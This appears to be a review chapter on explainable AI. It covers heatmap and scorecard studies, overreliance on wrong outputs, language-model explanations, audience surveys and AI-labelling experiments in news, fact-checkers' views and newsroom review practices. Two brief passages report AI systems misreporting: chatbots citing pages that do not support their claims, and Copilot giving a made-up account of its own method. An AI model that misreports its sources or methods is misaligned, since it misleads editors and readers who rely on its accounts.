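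In a prediction test, people study a model's explanations and then predict its output on new cases. In an error-spotting test, they see an output with its explanation and judge whether the output is right. In a decision test, they do the model's task, such as identifying a bird, with the model's help. Researchers also measure trust by asking people how much they trust the model or by counting how often they accept its output.

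The flood recogniser that responds to orange jackets shows how these measures can diverge. Suppose a picture editor learns from heatmaps highlighting the jackets to expect the label "flood" for a photograph of roadworks. The editor can now predict the model better, but would have rejected the label without the heatmaps, because anyone can see that the street is dry. The editor will probably also trust the recogniser less, although the heatmaps have worked as they should.

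Raising people's trust in a system is not a success if they also trust its wrong answers. For example, if an image recogniser labels 100 photographs and gets 80 right, a picture desk that trusts every label will accept 20 wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Wrong labels accepted, out of 20 | 8 | 18 |
| All labels accepted | 78 | 96 |
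| Right decisions | 82 | 80 |

The desk now publishes 18 wrong labels instead of 8 and makes fewer right decisions overall, but a study of trust would count the rise from 78 to 96 as an improvement. Researchers call accepting wrong output overreliance.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of people working with heatmaps. In several of them, people who saw heatmaps agreed with the model more often without becoming more accurate, and some repeated its mistakes. In one study, heatmaps led medical specialists to diagnose disease in normal images.

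People may also react very little to the quality of an explanation. For *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020) recruited 1,058 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to guess ages from photographs of faces. Some participants guessed unaided, some saw a model's guess, and some saw the guess with a heatmap. Some heatmaps were genuine, some came from a second model that had learned to use the brightness of the background, and some were random patterns near the edge of the picture. The guess always came from the same model.

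| What participants saw | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 |
| Model's guess | 8.4 |
| Guess and genuine heatmap | 8.0 |
| Guess and heatmap from the second model | 8.5 |
| Guess and random heatmap | 8.7 |
| Guess from a model presented as "Pat", with a picture | 8.0 |

Seeing the model's guess helped participants, but none of the heatmaps made a statistically significant further difference. The researchers measured trust by how close people's answers were to the model's, and random heatmaps did not significantly reduce it. Participants rated the random heatmaps 4.71 out of 7 for being easy to understand and reasonable, compared with 5.37 for the genuine ones. One participant noticed that the model had done poorly at recognising faces but went along with it because "the ages sound mostly correct".

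### Predicting an image recogniser's answers

The researchers who developed TCAV, the concept method described earlier, ran an early test in the late 2010s. They trained networks on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers that had captions written on them. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to find out whether each one relied more on the object or on the caption. Then 50 Mechanical Turk workers looked at heatmaps and rated how important the object and the caption were to the network.

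The workers identified the more important of the two 52 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The experiment covered only two types of heatmap and three kinds of object, so the result may not hold for other heatmaps. The workers also judged what the network relied on, which is slightly different from predicting its answer.

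In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each answer, participants studied 12 similar photographs and the network's results for them. Half the participants also saw heatmaps for these examples, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation.

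Participants with heatmaps predicted the network's answers correctly 60.7 percent of the time, and those without them 55.1 percent of the time. The difference was barely statistically significant. With or without heatmaps, people did worse than chance on the network's mistakes. They correctly predicted 46.9 percent of its false alarms and 36.7 percent of the animals it missed, although the paper's conclusion gives somewhat higher figures, also below 50 percent. They expected the network to be right 67.3 percent of the time, but it was right on only 42.9 percent of the pictures. The researchers had deliberately chosen many pictures that the network got wrong, so anyone who assumed that it usually worked was bound to do badly.

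The heatmaps did change what people noticed. Participants also listed the features they thought the network used. Features with a definite location, such as legs or an outline, made up 83.9 percent of those listed by people who saw heatmaps and 54.6 percent of those listed by the rest. Heatmaps cannot easily show the influence of poor lighting or low contrast, because these affect the whole picture. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that people who study heatmaps may therefore give such causes too little weight.

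Experience with machine learning does not seem to solve the problem. In Im, Andreas and Zhou's *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* (2023), people with such experience predicted whether a network would change its answer after part of a picture was blurred. They were right 56.9 percent of the time without explanations and between 58.3 and 65.3 percent with two common types of heatmap. Even when they saw an artificial heatmap designed to reveal the answer for the test pictures themselves, they were right only 68.1 percent of the time. None of these differences was statistically significant, though the study was too small to detect a modest benefit.

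Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026), in *AtomEx*, tried to give people a rule they could apply themselves. Their software builds a simpler model that approximates a trained image recogniser. The software finds parts that recur across pictures, such as wheels or rows of windows, and gives each part points if it covers enough of the picture. The simpler model answers yes if the total reaches a set number. The scorecard for school buses requires 5 points. One bus scored 14, and an ambulance scored 2, for its wheels.

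Thirty volunteers studied scorecards for three recognisers, each with six solved examples, and then predicted each recogniser's answers on eight new photographs. The researchers did not tell them that the recognisers detected prairie chickens, beagles and school buses. Participants predicted 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 50 percent expected from guessing. They did best on beagles, at 65.0 percent. They scored 56.7 percent on prairie chickens, which was not significantly better than chance.

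Someone who applied the scorecards perfectly would have scored 87.5 percent, so participants used only part of the information available to them. The study had no group that saw the solved examples without a scorecard, so it is impossible to tell how much the scorecards helped. The overall result cannot be compared with the 60.7 percent from 2020, though the two are almost the same, because Tredowicz and colleagues used different pictures and deliberately chose many objects that looked like the target.

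### When people follow an explanation that is wrong

For three of the AtomEx photographs, the scorecard gave "yes" but the recogniser's answer was "no". Participants matched the recogniser on these only 30.0 percent of the time, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Anyone who followed the scorecards perfectly would have got all three wrong, so the low score suggests that participants had learned something from the explanation and that it misled them. An explanation that is unfaithful in a particular case can leave people worse off than having none.

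The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from three photographs and participants tended to answer "yes" anyway. They did so for 64.9 percent of all the photographs, compared with 70.0 percent for these three. The other look-alikes are a better comparison. Participants answered "yes" to 63.3 percent of those that both the scorecard and the recogniser accepted, but to only 46.7 percent of those that both rejected. This suggests that the scorecards had some influence, although the accepted look-alikes may have looked more like the target.

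The scorecards and the recogniser disagree most often on the pictures for which an editor would most want help. Across 20 randomly chosen categories, the scorecards agreed with the recogniser 98.4 percent of the time, counting the pictures it accepted and those it rejected equally. But most of the rejected pictures were easy. When the researchers used rejected pictures from the five most similar categories, the scorecards wrongly accepted 38 percent of them.

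### Making decisions with a model's help

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 studies in which people made decisions that were either right or wrong. It left out studies that asked people to predict what the model would do, which is rarely an editor's goal. It expresses each difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual scores vary.

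People who had AI answers with explanations outperformed people who had no help by 0.52 standard deviations, and people who had the AI's answers alone by only 0.09. The two comparisons draw on partly different studies, but they suggest that most of the benefit comes from the answers.

A difference of d standard deviations can be converted into the chance that a randomly chosen person with explanations outscores a randomly chosen person without them. If both groups' scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, that chance is

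P = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. For d = 0.09, the formula gives Φ(0.064), or about 52.5 percent, compared with 50 percent if explanations made no difference. For the comparison with no help, d = 0.52 gives about 64 percent.

Even the estimate of 0.09 may be too high. Haag also rated each study's risk of bias, for example from a poor method of assigning people to groups. The benefit over AI alone was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk. The second figure was not statistically significant, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.14. The results of the low-risk studies are therefore compatible with a small average benefit but hard to reconcile with a large one.

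The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average benefit over AI alone was 0.11 for explanations that score parts of the input, 0.07 for those that show similar examples, and −0.02 for those that describe what would have changed the answer. The analysis covers only accuracy, so explanations might still save time or help people learn.

An average can also hide tasks in which explanations work well. In Müller's review, heatmaps were most consistently useful for discovering that a model relied on something it should not, such as a watermark. They also helped people learn to tell similar categories apart when researchers used them as feedback during training. They did little for people who were simply classifying pictures of everyday objects or similar bird species.

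Müller also found that heatmaps usually helped people assess the model when its answer was wrong, perhaps because an odd highlight drew attention to a fault. Heatmaps helped people classify the picture themselves only when the model was right, because the highlights then pointed to the relevant detail. An editor checking a label does not know in advance whether it is right, so cannot know whether the heatmap is likely to help.

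### Explanations and reported trust

Explanations tend to go with higher trust, but the link is weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and reported a correlation of 0.194 between explainability and trust (0.196 in their table of results), where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring either figure gives about 0.04, so differences in explainability account for roughly 4 percent of the variation in trust. Atf and Lewis call the correlation "moderate" in their abstract and "weak" in their results, and it is weak by the scale they cite.

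The correlation does not show that explanations cause trust, since people who already trust a system may be more inclined to find it understandable. Atf and Lewis wrote that they excluded qualitative research, but they also counted 30 studies that measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation. Most of the research concerned systems that do not generate text or pictures, so the correlation may not apply to chatbots.

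Even a strong correlation would not show whether explanations help, because it would combine trust in right answers with trust in wrong ones. The picture desk in the earlier example needed to tell the two apart.

### Explanations and sources in generated text

A text generator can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made participants rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contained an inconsistency.

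A text might contain an inconsistency, such as a council of eight members approving a plan by seven votes to two. Readers can see that something is wrong without looking anything up. But if a text generator writes more coherently, readers will see fewer such warnings, even if its facts are no more reliable.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that people overestimated a model's accuracy when they read its usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even when the answers were no more accurate. An editor who asks a chatbot for a longer justification of a claim may therefore become more confident in the claim without learning anything that supports it.

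The researchers then changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's confidence, which they could estimate from its internal probabilities. People's confidence moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This remedy works only if the model is less confident when it is wrong. It also requires the developer to let the model's answers express doubt, which ChatGPT's answers rarely did in the Tow Center's citation audit.

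### The cost of checking

The leading account of these mixed results is that an explanation helps people decide only to the extent that it makes the model's answer easier to check. Fok and Weld (2023) argued this in *In Search of Verifiability* after finding that explanations seldom enabled people and AI together to do better than either could alone.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues proposed in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit of getting it right. Across five experiments, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The difficulty of the maze, the difficulty of the explanation and the money at stake all affected overreliance, which means accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Explanations could reduce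 overreliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check.

A simple calculation shows the trade-off. If a check always catches a mistake, it is worth making when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the answer is wrong, L is the time lost if a mistake gets through, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose a chatbot's figures are wrong 10 percent of the time and correcting a published error takes 60 minutes. The expected loss is 6 minutes per figure. Searching a council's website for 15 minutes would then not be worthwhile, whereas opening a link to the right page of the minutes for one minute would be. For a newsroom, L should also include the damage to its reputation, which could justify the longer search.

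This account fits much of the evidence. Sources and visible inconsistencies help people detect wrong answers, and both made people rely less on wrong answers in the experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues. A heatmap that highlights wrinkles does not help anyone check whether a person is 43 or 51. For a picture of an everyday object, looking at it is already the quickest way to check the answer, so a heatmap saves no effort.

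An experiment with an unfamiliar script supports the account more directly. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, recruited 98 native English speakers online to judge whether a model had read handwritten digits correctly. The digits were in Kannada, a script used in southern India, and the study was designed for people who did not know it. Participants would have found this hard without help, but they saw each digit with three examples of the digit the model had chosen, so they could compare shapes.

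One group saw the examples that the network treated as most similar to the handwritten digit, while the other saw typical examples of the digit the network had chosen. If the network misreads an untidy 4 as a 5, the most similar examples may be equally untidy 5s, which make the mistake look reasonable. Typical 5s make it easier to see how the 4 differs.

People who saw typical examples rated the model's wrong answers 2.49 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 2.83 in the other group. Ratings of its right answers were almost identical, at 4.33 and 4.35, so the typical examples did not just make people more suspicious of every answer. The typical examples also helped people decide faster. Every participant saw examples of some kind, so the study shows that the choice of examples matters, but not how much examples help overall.

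Other results are harder to fit into the account. The artificial heatmaps that Im and colleagues designed to reveal the answer should have made checking very easy, yet they produced no significant gain. Participants interpreted the heatmaps in widely different ways, although simple rules determined what was highlighted. The effort of checking must therefore include working out what an explanation means. The AtomEx scorecards may also have taken a lot of effort to use, since people had to recognise each part, judge its area and add up the points.

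When the effort of checking is defined this broadly, the account could be used to explain any result after the fact. Whenever an explanation fails, someone can conclude that checking must have been too hard. The maze experiments avoid this problem because the researchers set the difficulty beforehand and then measured its effect. Few studies of heatmaps or chatbots have done the same, so the account is a plausible guide for designers but not yet an established law.

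A quick check also has to test the right thing. People can easily confirm that a heatmap covers an object or that a link opens, but neither check establishes that the image's label or the cited claim is correct.

### People who cannot use visual explanations

Heatmaps are no use to people who cannot see them. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviews 79 studies in which users evaluated explanations. Only three discussed accessibility, mainly the use of colours that colour-blind people can distinguish. Only one included participants who reported a visual impairment, and it gave few details about them.

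The problem extends beyond heatmaps, since SHAP and LIME, the most common methods in the review, usually present their scores as charts. The AtomEx study identified the parts on its scorecards by colours, including red and green, which many colour-blind people confuse. Names such as "wheels" would be easier to use, and a screen reader could read them aloud with the points.

To put a heatmap into words, someone has to decide whether a red patch shows "the cars", "the lower left corner" or "the edge of the water". The network may have responded to any of these, so the wording can introduce an error that the heatmap did not contain. Giving both the location and the visible object would at least let the listener ask a colleague to check the description.

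Peixoto and colleagues also built a prototype around a fictional traffic manager with sight loss, whom they created with specialists from the Canadian National Institute for the Blind. Their preliminary findings suggest that people who do not use visual displays understand simplified explanations better than detailed ones. The researchers recommend presenting explanations in more than one form. But a shorter explanation omits more of the model's behaviour, so these users should also be able to ask for the detail.

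### What studies of crowd workers leave out

Much of this evidence comes from people who do small online tasks for pay. At least 62 percent of the studies in Müller's review used people without specialist knowledge, mostly recruited through Mechanical Turk. About 69 percent of the studies used general collections of pictures that non-specialists can easily classify. Only about 9 percent involved specialists in what the pictures showed.

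Experiments with crowd workers may exaggerate how often a newsroom would accept a wrong label. A picture editor who accepts one may have to publish a correction and answer to the person in the photograph, so the editor has a stronger reason to check than a crowd worker, who may lose a small bonus. The editor can also ring the photographer or run a reverse image search, which most experiments don't allow.

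They could also underestimate it. Ford and Keane made half of the model's answers wrong, and Alqaraawi and colleagues more than half. A system in daily use might make one mistake in 50, and an editor who has just approved 49 correct captions may look less carefully at the next. Experiments that last less than an hour cannot measure this effect or show whether people get better at reading explanations after weeks of practice.

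The studies of specialists in Müller's review give little reason to expect that professional knowledge helps people use heatmaps. Heatmaps usually did not make doctors more accurate at classifying medical images, and they did not help experts find mines in sonar images. Journalists have different skills, and testing them would require their own material, their usual tools and a realistic rate of errors.

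## Surveys and labelling experiments with news audiences

In most of the experiments described so far, participants did tasks that researchers had set, such as guessing ages or identifying digits. Surveys ask thousands of people about the news and chatbots they use in daily life. They record attitudes and reported behaviour, which may differ from what people actually do.

### A survey in nine countries

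The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of people in Argentina, Australia, Denmark, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. The institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, ran similar surveys in six of those countries in 2024 and 2025. According to an unofficial online summary, fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), the polling company YouGov questioned about 2,000 people per country between 14 August and 28 September 2026.

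Such samples match the national population on characteristics such as age, gender and region, but their members volunteered for online panels. Researchers therefore cannot calculate a conventional margin of error, and people who are rarely online tend to be under-represented. *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) generally disregards differences of two percentage points or less for this reason.

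AI use has grown quickly. The table combines their figures with those from *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026). The 38 percent figure is an average across all nine countries, and the other figures cover the original six.

| In the past week | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a standalone AI system such as ChatGPT | 18% | 34% | 51% |
| Used AI to get information | 11% | 24% | 38% |
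| Used AI to get news | 3% | 6% | 9% |

Attitudes to AI-made news have hardly changed. In 2025, 12 percent of people were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 21 percent with news made mostly by AI with some human oversight. In 2026, the figures were 12 and 19 percent (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news*). The drop from 21 to 19 is too small to interpret, especially as the survey had added three countries.

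In 2025, 62 percent of respondents were comfortable with news made entirely by a journalist, and 43 percent with news made mostly by a journalist with some help from AI. Simon and colleagues call the difference in comfort between AI-led and human-led news the "comfort gap". The gap between news made entirely by AI and news made entirely by a journalist was 50 points. It was larger in the UK and Denmark and smaller in Japan and Argentina.

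Comfort also depended on the task. Of the respondents, 55 percent accepted AI for correcting spelling and grammar and 53 percent for translating. Only 33 percent accepted it for writing an article's text, and 26 percent for creating a realistic image when no photograph was available.

In 2026, 24 percent of respondents said they had seen a label in the past week stating that AI had helped to make something. In 2025, 19 percent said they saw such labels on news daily, and another 9 percent weekly. The questions and countries differed, so these figures do not show that labels have become rarer. In both years most respondents did not recall seeing labels regularly, although 77 percent of those surveyed in 2025 used news every day.

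### The belief that AI makes news less transparent

In 2024 the Reuters Institute found that people tended to expect news produced mostly by AI to be less trustworthy and less transparent than news from a journalist, but more up to date. It asked again in 2025 and subtracted the percentage of people who expected less of each quality from the percentage who expected more. The scores were −8 for "transparent", −19 for "trustworthy", +22 for "up to date" and +39 for "cheaper to make". These expectations were slightly stronger than in 2024, and fg-zettelkasten lists the same ones about cost, transparency and trustworthiness for 2026.

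A score of −8 is only slightly negative. It would result if 22 percent expected more transparency, 30 percent expected less, and the rest expected no difference or had no opinion. The question also did not distinguish between a newsroom that hides its use of AI and a model whose output nobody can explain.

Some of the scepticism seems to be about the news media rather than AI. In 2025, only 33 percent of people thought journalists always or often checked AI output before publishing it. The figure was 57 percent among those who strongly trusted the news in their country and 19 percent among those who strongly distrusted it. Few respondents can have known what newsrooms do, so most probably relied on their general opinion of journalists. Simon and colleagues suggested that transparency measures may therefore not be enough on their own.

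### Trusted, but not for being more reliable

People who use AI mostly trust what it produces. In the 2026 survey, 75 percent of those who used it to answer factual questions trusted the answers, as did 72 percent of those who used it for news. But only 21 percent said they used AI because it gave them more reliable information than other sources, while 64 percent cited faster or easier answers and 56 percent cited being able to interact in ordinary language. Respondents could evidently give several reasons, since the percentages total more than 100.

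The figures measure different things, so they need not conflict. People may find a chatbot's answers good enough to accept but no better than a newspaper's. Similarly, someone can trust the train times on a phone, and use the phone because it is closer to hand, without thinking them more reliable than the board at the station.

The 75 percent figure also leaves out people who tried AI, distrusted it and stopped. In the six original countries, 18 percent of people had used AI for factual questions in the past week. If three quarters of them trusted the answers, those who did were about 14 percent of the population. Trust was lower among people who had come across AI-generated answers in a search engine, not necessarily by looking for them. In 2025, 50 percent of this group trusted the answers.

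The Digital News Report 2026, another survey by the institute, found that 44 percent of active users trusted AI-generated news and only 4 percent regularly clicked through to the original sources, according to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low*. The gap between 44 and 72 percent may come from the wording of the questions or the choice of countries, so neither number should be read as the level of public trust in chatbots.

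These results suggest that people can trust AI even when no one can explain its output. The proportion of people using AI for information more than tripled in two years, while the models remained opaque. Most of those users trusted the answers, and convenience mattered more to them than reliability.

The surveys suggest reasons other than opacity why so few people are comfortable with AI-made news. People expected AI to make news cheaper for publishers more than they expected it to improve the news, and most did not think journalists regularly checked its output. Opacity might still explain some of this discomfort, or put off people who avoid AI. To find out, researchers would have to give some people an explanation and see whether their trust changed.

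Nor can a survey show whether trust is deserved. That depends on how often the answers are right, which only audits can measure.

### What a label changes

Labelling experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than surveys because researchers decide at random who sees a label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested a label on 3,861 British adults in mid-2024. They drew their sample from randomly selected postal addresses, so it represents the public better than a panel of volunteers would. Everyone read an article, laid out like a BBC web page, about universal basic income (a regular payment to every citizen). For half of them, the article ended with an "AI" icon and a sentence identifying the report as generated by ChatGPT.

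Readers who saw the label rated the article 0.163 points less accurate on a five-point scale, or about 4 percent of the scale's range. They were also slightly less interested in learning more about the policy. The label had no significant effect on their support for the policy or their concern about misinformation in general. This may somewhat reassure editors who fear that one label will make readers suspicious of everything online, although the experiment covered only one article.

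In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon ran a similar experiment with 1,483 Americans recruited through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Software from a Californian start-up generated the articles, which covered the film *Barbie*, a summit of the BRICS countries and the criminal investigation of Hunter Biden, the US president's son. The researchers attributed all the articles to an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press".

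Participants who saw an AI label rated the outlet's trustworthiness at 5.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.9 for those who did not. The standard deviation of individual ratings was about 2.35, so the difference is about 0.17 standard deviations. If one reader were chosen at random from each group, the reader who saw no label would give the higher rating about 55 percent of the time, by the formula used earlier for explanations.

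Participants trusted the organisation less, but their ratings of the articles' accuracy and fairness did not differ significantly. Wang and colleagues did find lower accuracy ratings, possibly because their larger sample could detect a smaller effect, or because the British and American participants reacted differently. Wang and colleagues also note that some earlier experiments found no significant effect on credibility or quality.

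### Adding detail or sources

A label can say more than that AI was used. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026) compared one-line notices with detailed ones. The researchers recruited 40 people around a research institute but analysed only 34, because the other six had failed to notice or read at least one of the notices. Each participant read four articles without disclosure, then eight more that carried either a one-line or a detailed notice. The detailed notice listed the tasks AI had performed, stated that people had reviewed the article and gave an address for reporting errors.

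After each article, participants could spend a token to see its source. After each set of four, they decided whether they would subscribe to the outlet.

| | No disclosure | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in political articles (out of 15) | 10.6 | 10.7 | 10.7 |
| Trust in lifestyle articles (out of 15) | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Source checks per 100 articles | 31 | 42 | 46 |
| Would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

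The one-line notice did not reduce trust, but the detailed one did for lifestyle articles. The overall fall in subscriptions with detailed notices narrowly missed statistical significance. The fall was significant only for articles that AI had largely written.

The study is too small for firm conclusions. Fewer than 20 people saw each type of notice, and all of them had experience with AI tools. Everyone also read the articles without disclosure first, so some of the change may have come from practice or tiredness. The rise in source checks is especially hard to interpret because more participants said they checked out of interest in the topic than for reasons of trust. But the one-line and detailed notices appeared at the same stage of the experiment, so reading order does not bias the comparison between them.

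Details about the newsroom's process may not help because readers cannot check them. In this experiment, the detailed notice for largely AI-written articles said that human editors had reviewed the final version. The researchers had used those articles without human edits, except for deleting a paragraph where necessary for length, but participants could not tell this from the notice.

A list of sources worked better. Toff and Simon gave some participants links to the articles from which the software had generated the story, and the label reduced trust mainly when these links were missing. The list had no significant effect on trust when averaged over labelled and unlabelled articles, and its apparent effect on perceived accuracy fell short of the usual 5 percent threshold for significance.

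This fits the earlier finding that sources made people less likely to rely on a model's wrong answers, since a link gives readers something to check. But every source list in Toff and Simon's experiment was genuine. Audits have found chatbots citing pages that do not support their claims, and a list of such pages might reassure readers just as much.

General information about AI may also soften the reaction to the label. Wang and colleagues gave half their participants a short text before the article, explaining what generative AI is and that news media had started using it. They expected this text to increase the drop in perceived accuracy caused by the label, but it reduced the drop by 0.160 points. Since the groups were nearly equal in size, this implies that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points without the text and 0.08 with it.

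The researchers suggest that the penalty came partly from unfamiliarity. About half of their participants had heard little or nothing about generative AI. If they are right, the penalty may have shrunk now that half of people in the Reuters Institute's core countries use AI every week. A 2024 experiment can't show whether it has, and the surveys show no matching rise in comfort with AI-made news.

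### The disclosure dilemma

More than 80 percent of Toff and Simon's participants said that news organisations should alert their audience when they use AI. Of these, 78 percent wanted a note explaining how AI was used. Yet the label made participants trust the outlet less. Toff and Simon call this the "dilemma of AI disclosure", because a newsroom that discloses its use of AI, as its readers ask, may lose some trust it would have kept by staying silent. Summarising the research in CNTI's *Helping the Public Navigate the Role of AI in News*, Simon calls the idea that more transparency always helps "mostly a normative assumption", but adds that the effects in the study were small.

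Prajod and colleagues found the same tension over detail, with 22 of their 34 participants preferring the detailed notice, which lowered trust. Eight of the 11 who preferred the one-line notice suggested adding a way to open more information, such as a link or an icon. That design would suit both groups, but the researchers did not test it.

Readers may want AI labels so that they can be more careful with labelled articles, just as shoppers may want palm oil labelled so that they can avoid it. If so, readers can consistently ask for labels and then trust labelled articles less, and the fall in trust is a sign that the labels work.

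Whether the fall is justified depends on whether the labelled articles are less accurate than the unlabelled ones. Suppose 95 of every 100 articles by an outlet's journalists are free of serious errors, but only 85 of every 100 that it generates with AI. A reader is then right to be less confident in an article labelled as AI-generated, even though most such articles are sound. If editors checked the AI articles until those were as accurate as the journalists' work, the same reaction would be a mistake. The experiments cannot show which case applies, because they measured readers' opinions without comparing the error rates of labelled and unlabelled news.

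In Toff and Simon's experiment, trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew most about how journalists work. Publishers might worry about disappointing their most loyal readers. Those readers may also best understand what an article lacks when no reporter has called a source, which somewhat supports the view that their caution was reasonable.

Prajod and colleagues cite an experiment by Altay and Gilardi in which an "AI-generated" label lowered the perceived accuracy of headlines whether they were true or false, and whether a person or a program had written them. Even if the caution it prompts is justified, such a label does not help readers pick out the false headlines. Wang and colleagues also warn that people may place too much trust in inaccurate unlabelled articles, because they assume a person wrote them.

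### Labels are not explanations

None of these three experiments gave readers a reason for anything in the article. Wang and colleagues described the technology in general, and Prajod and colleagues described the newsroom's process. Toff and Simon's list of sources came closest, but it did not show which source each sentence was based on. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether faithful explanations would make readers trust AI-made news more. The main evidence on that question is the weak correlation between explanation and trust described earlier, which comes largely from studies of other kinds of system.

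An experiment on explanations could use two versions of a report on a council vote, one with the correct vote count and one with a wrong count. Some readers would see only an AI label, and others would also see the passage in the minutes that the program took the figure from. Researchers could then compare how many readers in each group rejected the wrong version and accepted the correct one.

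## What editors ask for, what newsrooms do and what the law requires

Fact-checkers have to justify their verdicts in public, so they have firm views on what an explanation should contain. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals from five continents, eight from fact-checking organisations and two freelance investigative journalists. In video calls of about an hour in June and July 2024, they discussed claims the participants had recently checked, the tools they had used and what they understood of how those tools worked.

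### What fact-checkers want from an explanation

All ten stressed linking to sources so that readers can repeat the check. One Polish fact-checker described articles that direct readers to a website, then a database, then a page number. Eight also wanted software to list the sources behind its verdicts, which can be wrong. In an earlier study, journalists who tried one automated fact-checking tool judged that it had classified only 59 percent of claims correctly.

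The fact-checkers also look for court documents, official statistics and original recordings, and avoid news reports because these already contain someone's interpretation. Automated tools mostly draw on news articles, Wikipedia and earlier fact-checks. A tool could therefore link every statement to a real page and still not meet the fact-checkers' standard.

How much explanation participants wanted depended on the task. Few cared how software picks out claims worth checking, since they investigate each claim themselves. A Nigerian journalist had noticed that one such tool, made by Full Fact, tended to select sentences with figures or words like "highest", and found that this was enough understanding to work with the tool. For a verdict on whether a claim is true, participants wanted to see the evidence, the steps from the evidence to the verdict, and the reasons for any doubt.

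Participants wanted a tool's steps explained in terms of their own work. An American trainer of journalists recalled a tool that linked to a 20-page academic paper on deep learning, which she could not understand. She would rather have read that the tool had searched a person's tweets from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords. Seven participants also wanted to know about a tool's origins, especially its training data. Several had found that tools worked badly in languages other than English or with African accents.

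Four participants did not understand the confidence percentages that tools give. One asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said that 70 percent with no explanation would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason, such as that the key report came from a scientist with several retracted papers. Fact-checkers need the reason to decide what to do next. If a tool is unsure because two sources conflict, the fact-checker can compare them, but if the figures were never published, the fact-checker has to ring the ministry to get them.

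Participants disagreed about whether an explanation has to be faithful to the model. Three would accept an explanation that was easy to show readers even if it did not reflect how the tool worked. The American trainer worried that a tool might produce a made-up account of its method, as Copilot did in the photo audit described earlier. An easy explanation is less risky when it points to something people can check, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way.

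These requests come from ten people, and meeting them might not improve anyone's work. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which written explanations helped members of the public identify false information but did not help journalists.

### Detectors that return only a score

Tools for checking manipulated pictures and video fall furthest short of what participants wanted. Participants used detectors such as Hive Moderation and TrueMedia.org, which give a verdict on an uploaded file, often with a percentage such as 99.9%. An Indian fact-checker who was about half sure that a file was AI-generated said that a high score made him more confident, but he could not have told from the score whether the detector was wrong.

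Five participants dealt with this partly by running the same file through several detectors. That helps only if the detectors make different mistakes. Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 50 out of 1,000 genuine photographs. If their errors are unrelated, they will both flag only two or three of the same photographs. But if both mistake heavy compression for manipulation, they could flag the same 50, and the second detector would not catch any of the first one's errors.

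Some detectors add a heatmap, which shows where to look but not what is wrong there. A Polish fact-checker wanted video detectors to give the time and a screenshot of the moment when a speaker's lips move unnaturally, or the part of the sound wave that shows a cut. She could then show readers that one-second clip. According to Warren and colleagues, methods for highlighting such passages are limited to known kinds of flaw and are at an early stage for video.

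Better fakes will make this kind of explanation harder to provide. Participants had already seen extra fingers and waxy skin become less common in generated pictures. A detector may still pick up statistical traces that nobody can see, but an editor couldn't check them, even with a heatmap that accurately showed where they were. The desk would have to rely on other evidence, such as the photographer's original file, or on the detector's record with similar pictures.

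### How newsrooms are changing their checks

The journalist Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries for the Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* (August 2026). Almost every newsroom treated human review as its main safeguard for AI-generated content, and several interviewees described the strain this caused. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, said that the middle managers who were supposed to take on AI governance already had too much to do.

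An editor who needs six minutes to compare a generated summary with the original article can check 80 summaries in an eight-hour shift without a break. If the software produces 200 in that time, the editor has less than two and a half minutes for each.

Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted output its staff have to review. This protects the quality of each check, but Scroll gives up some of the extra output that AI makes possible.

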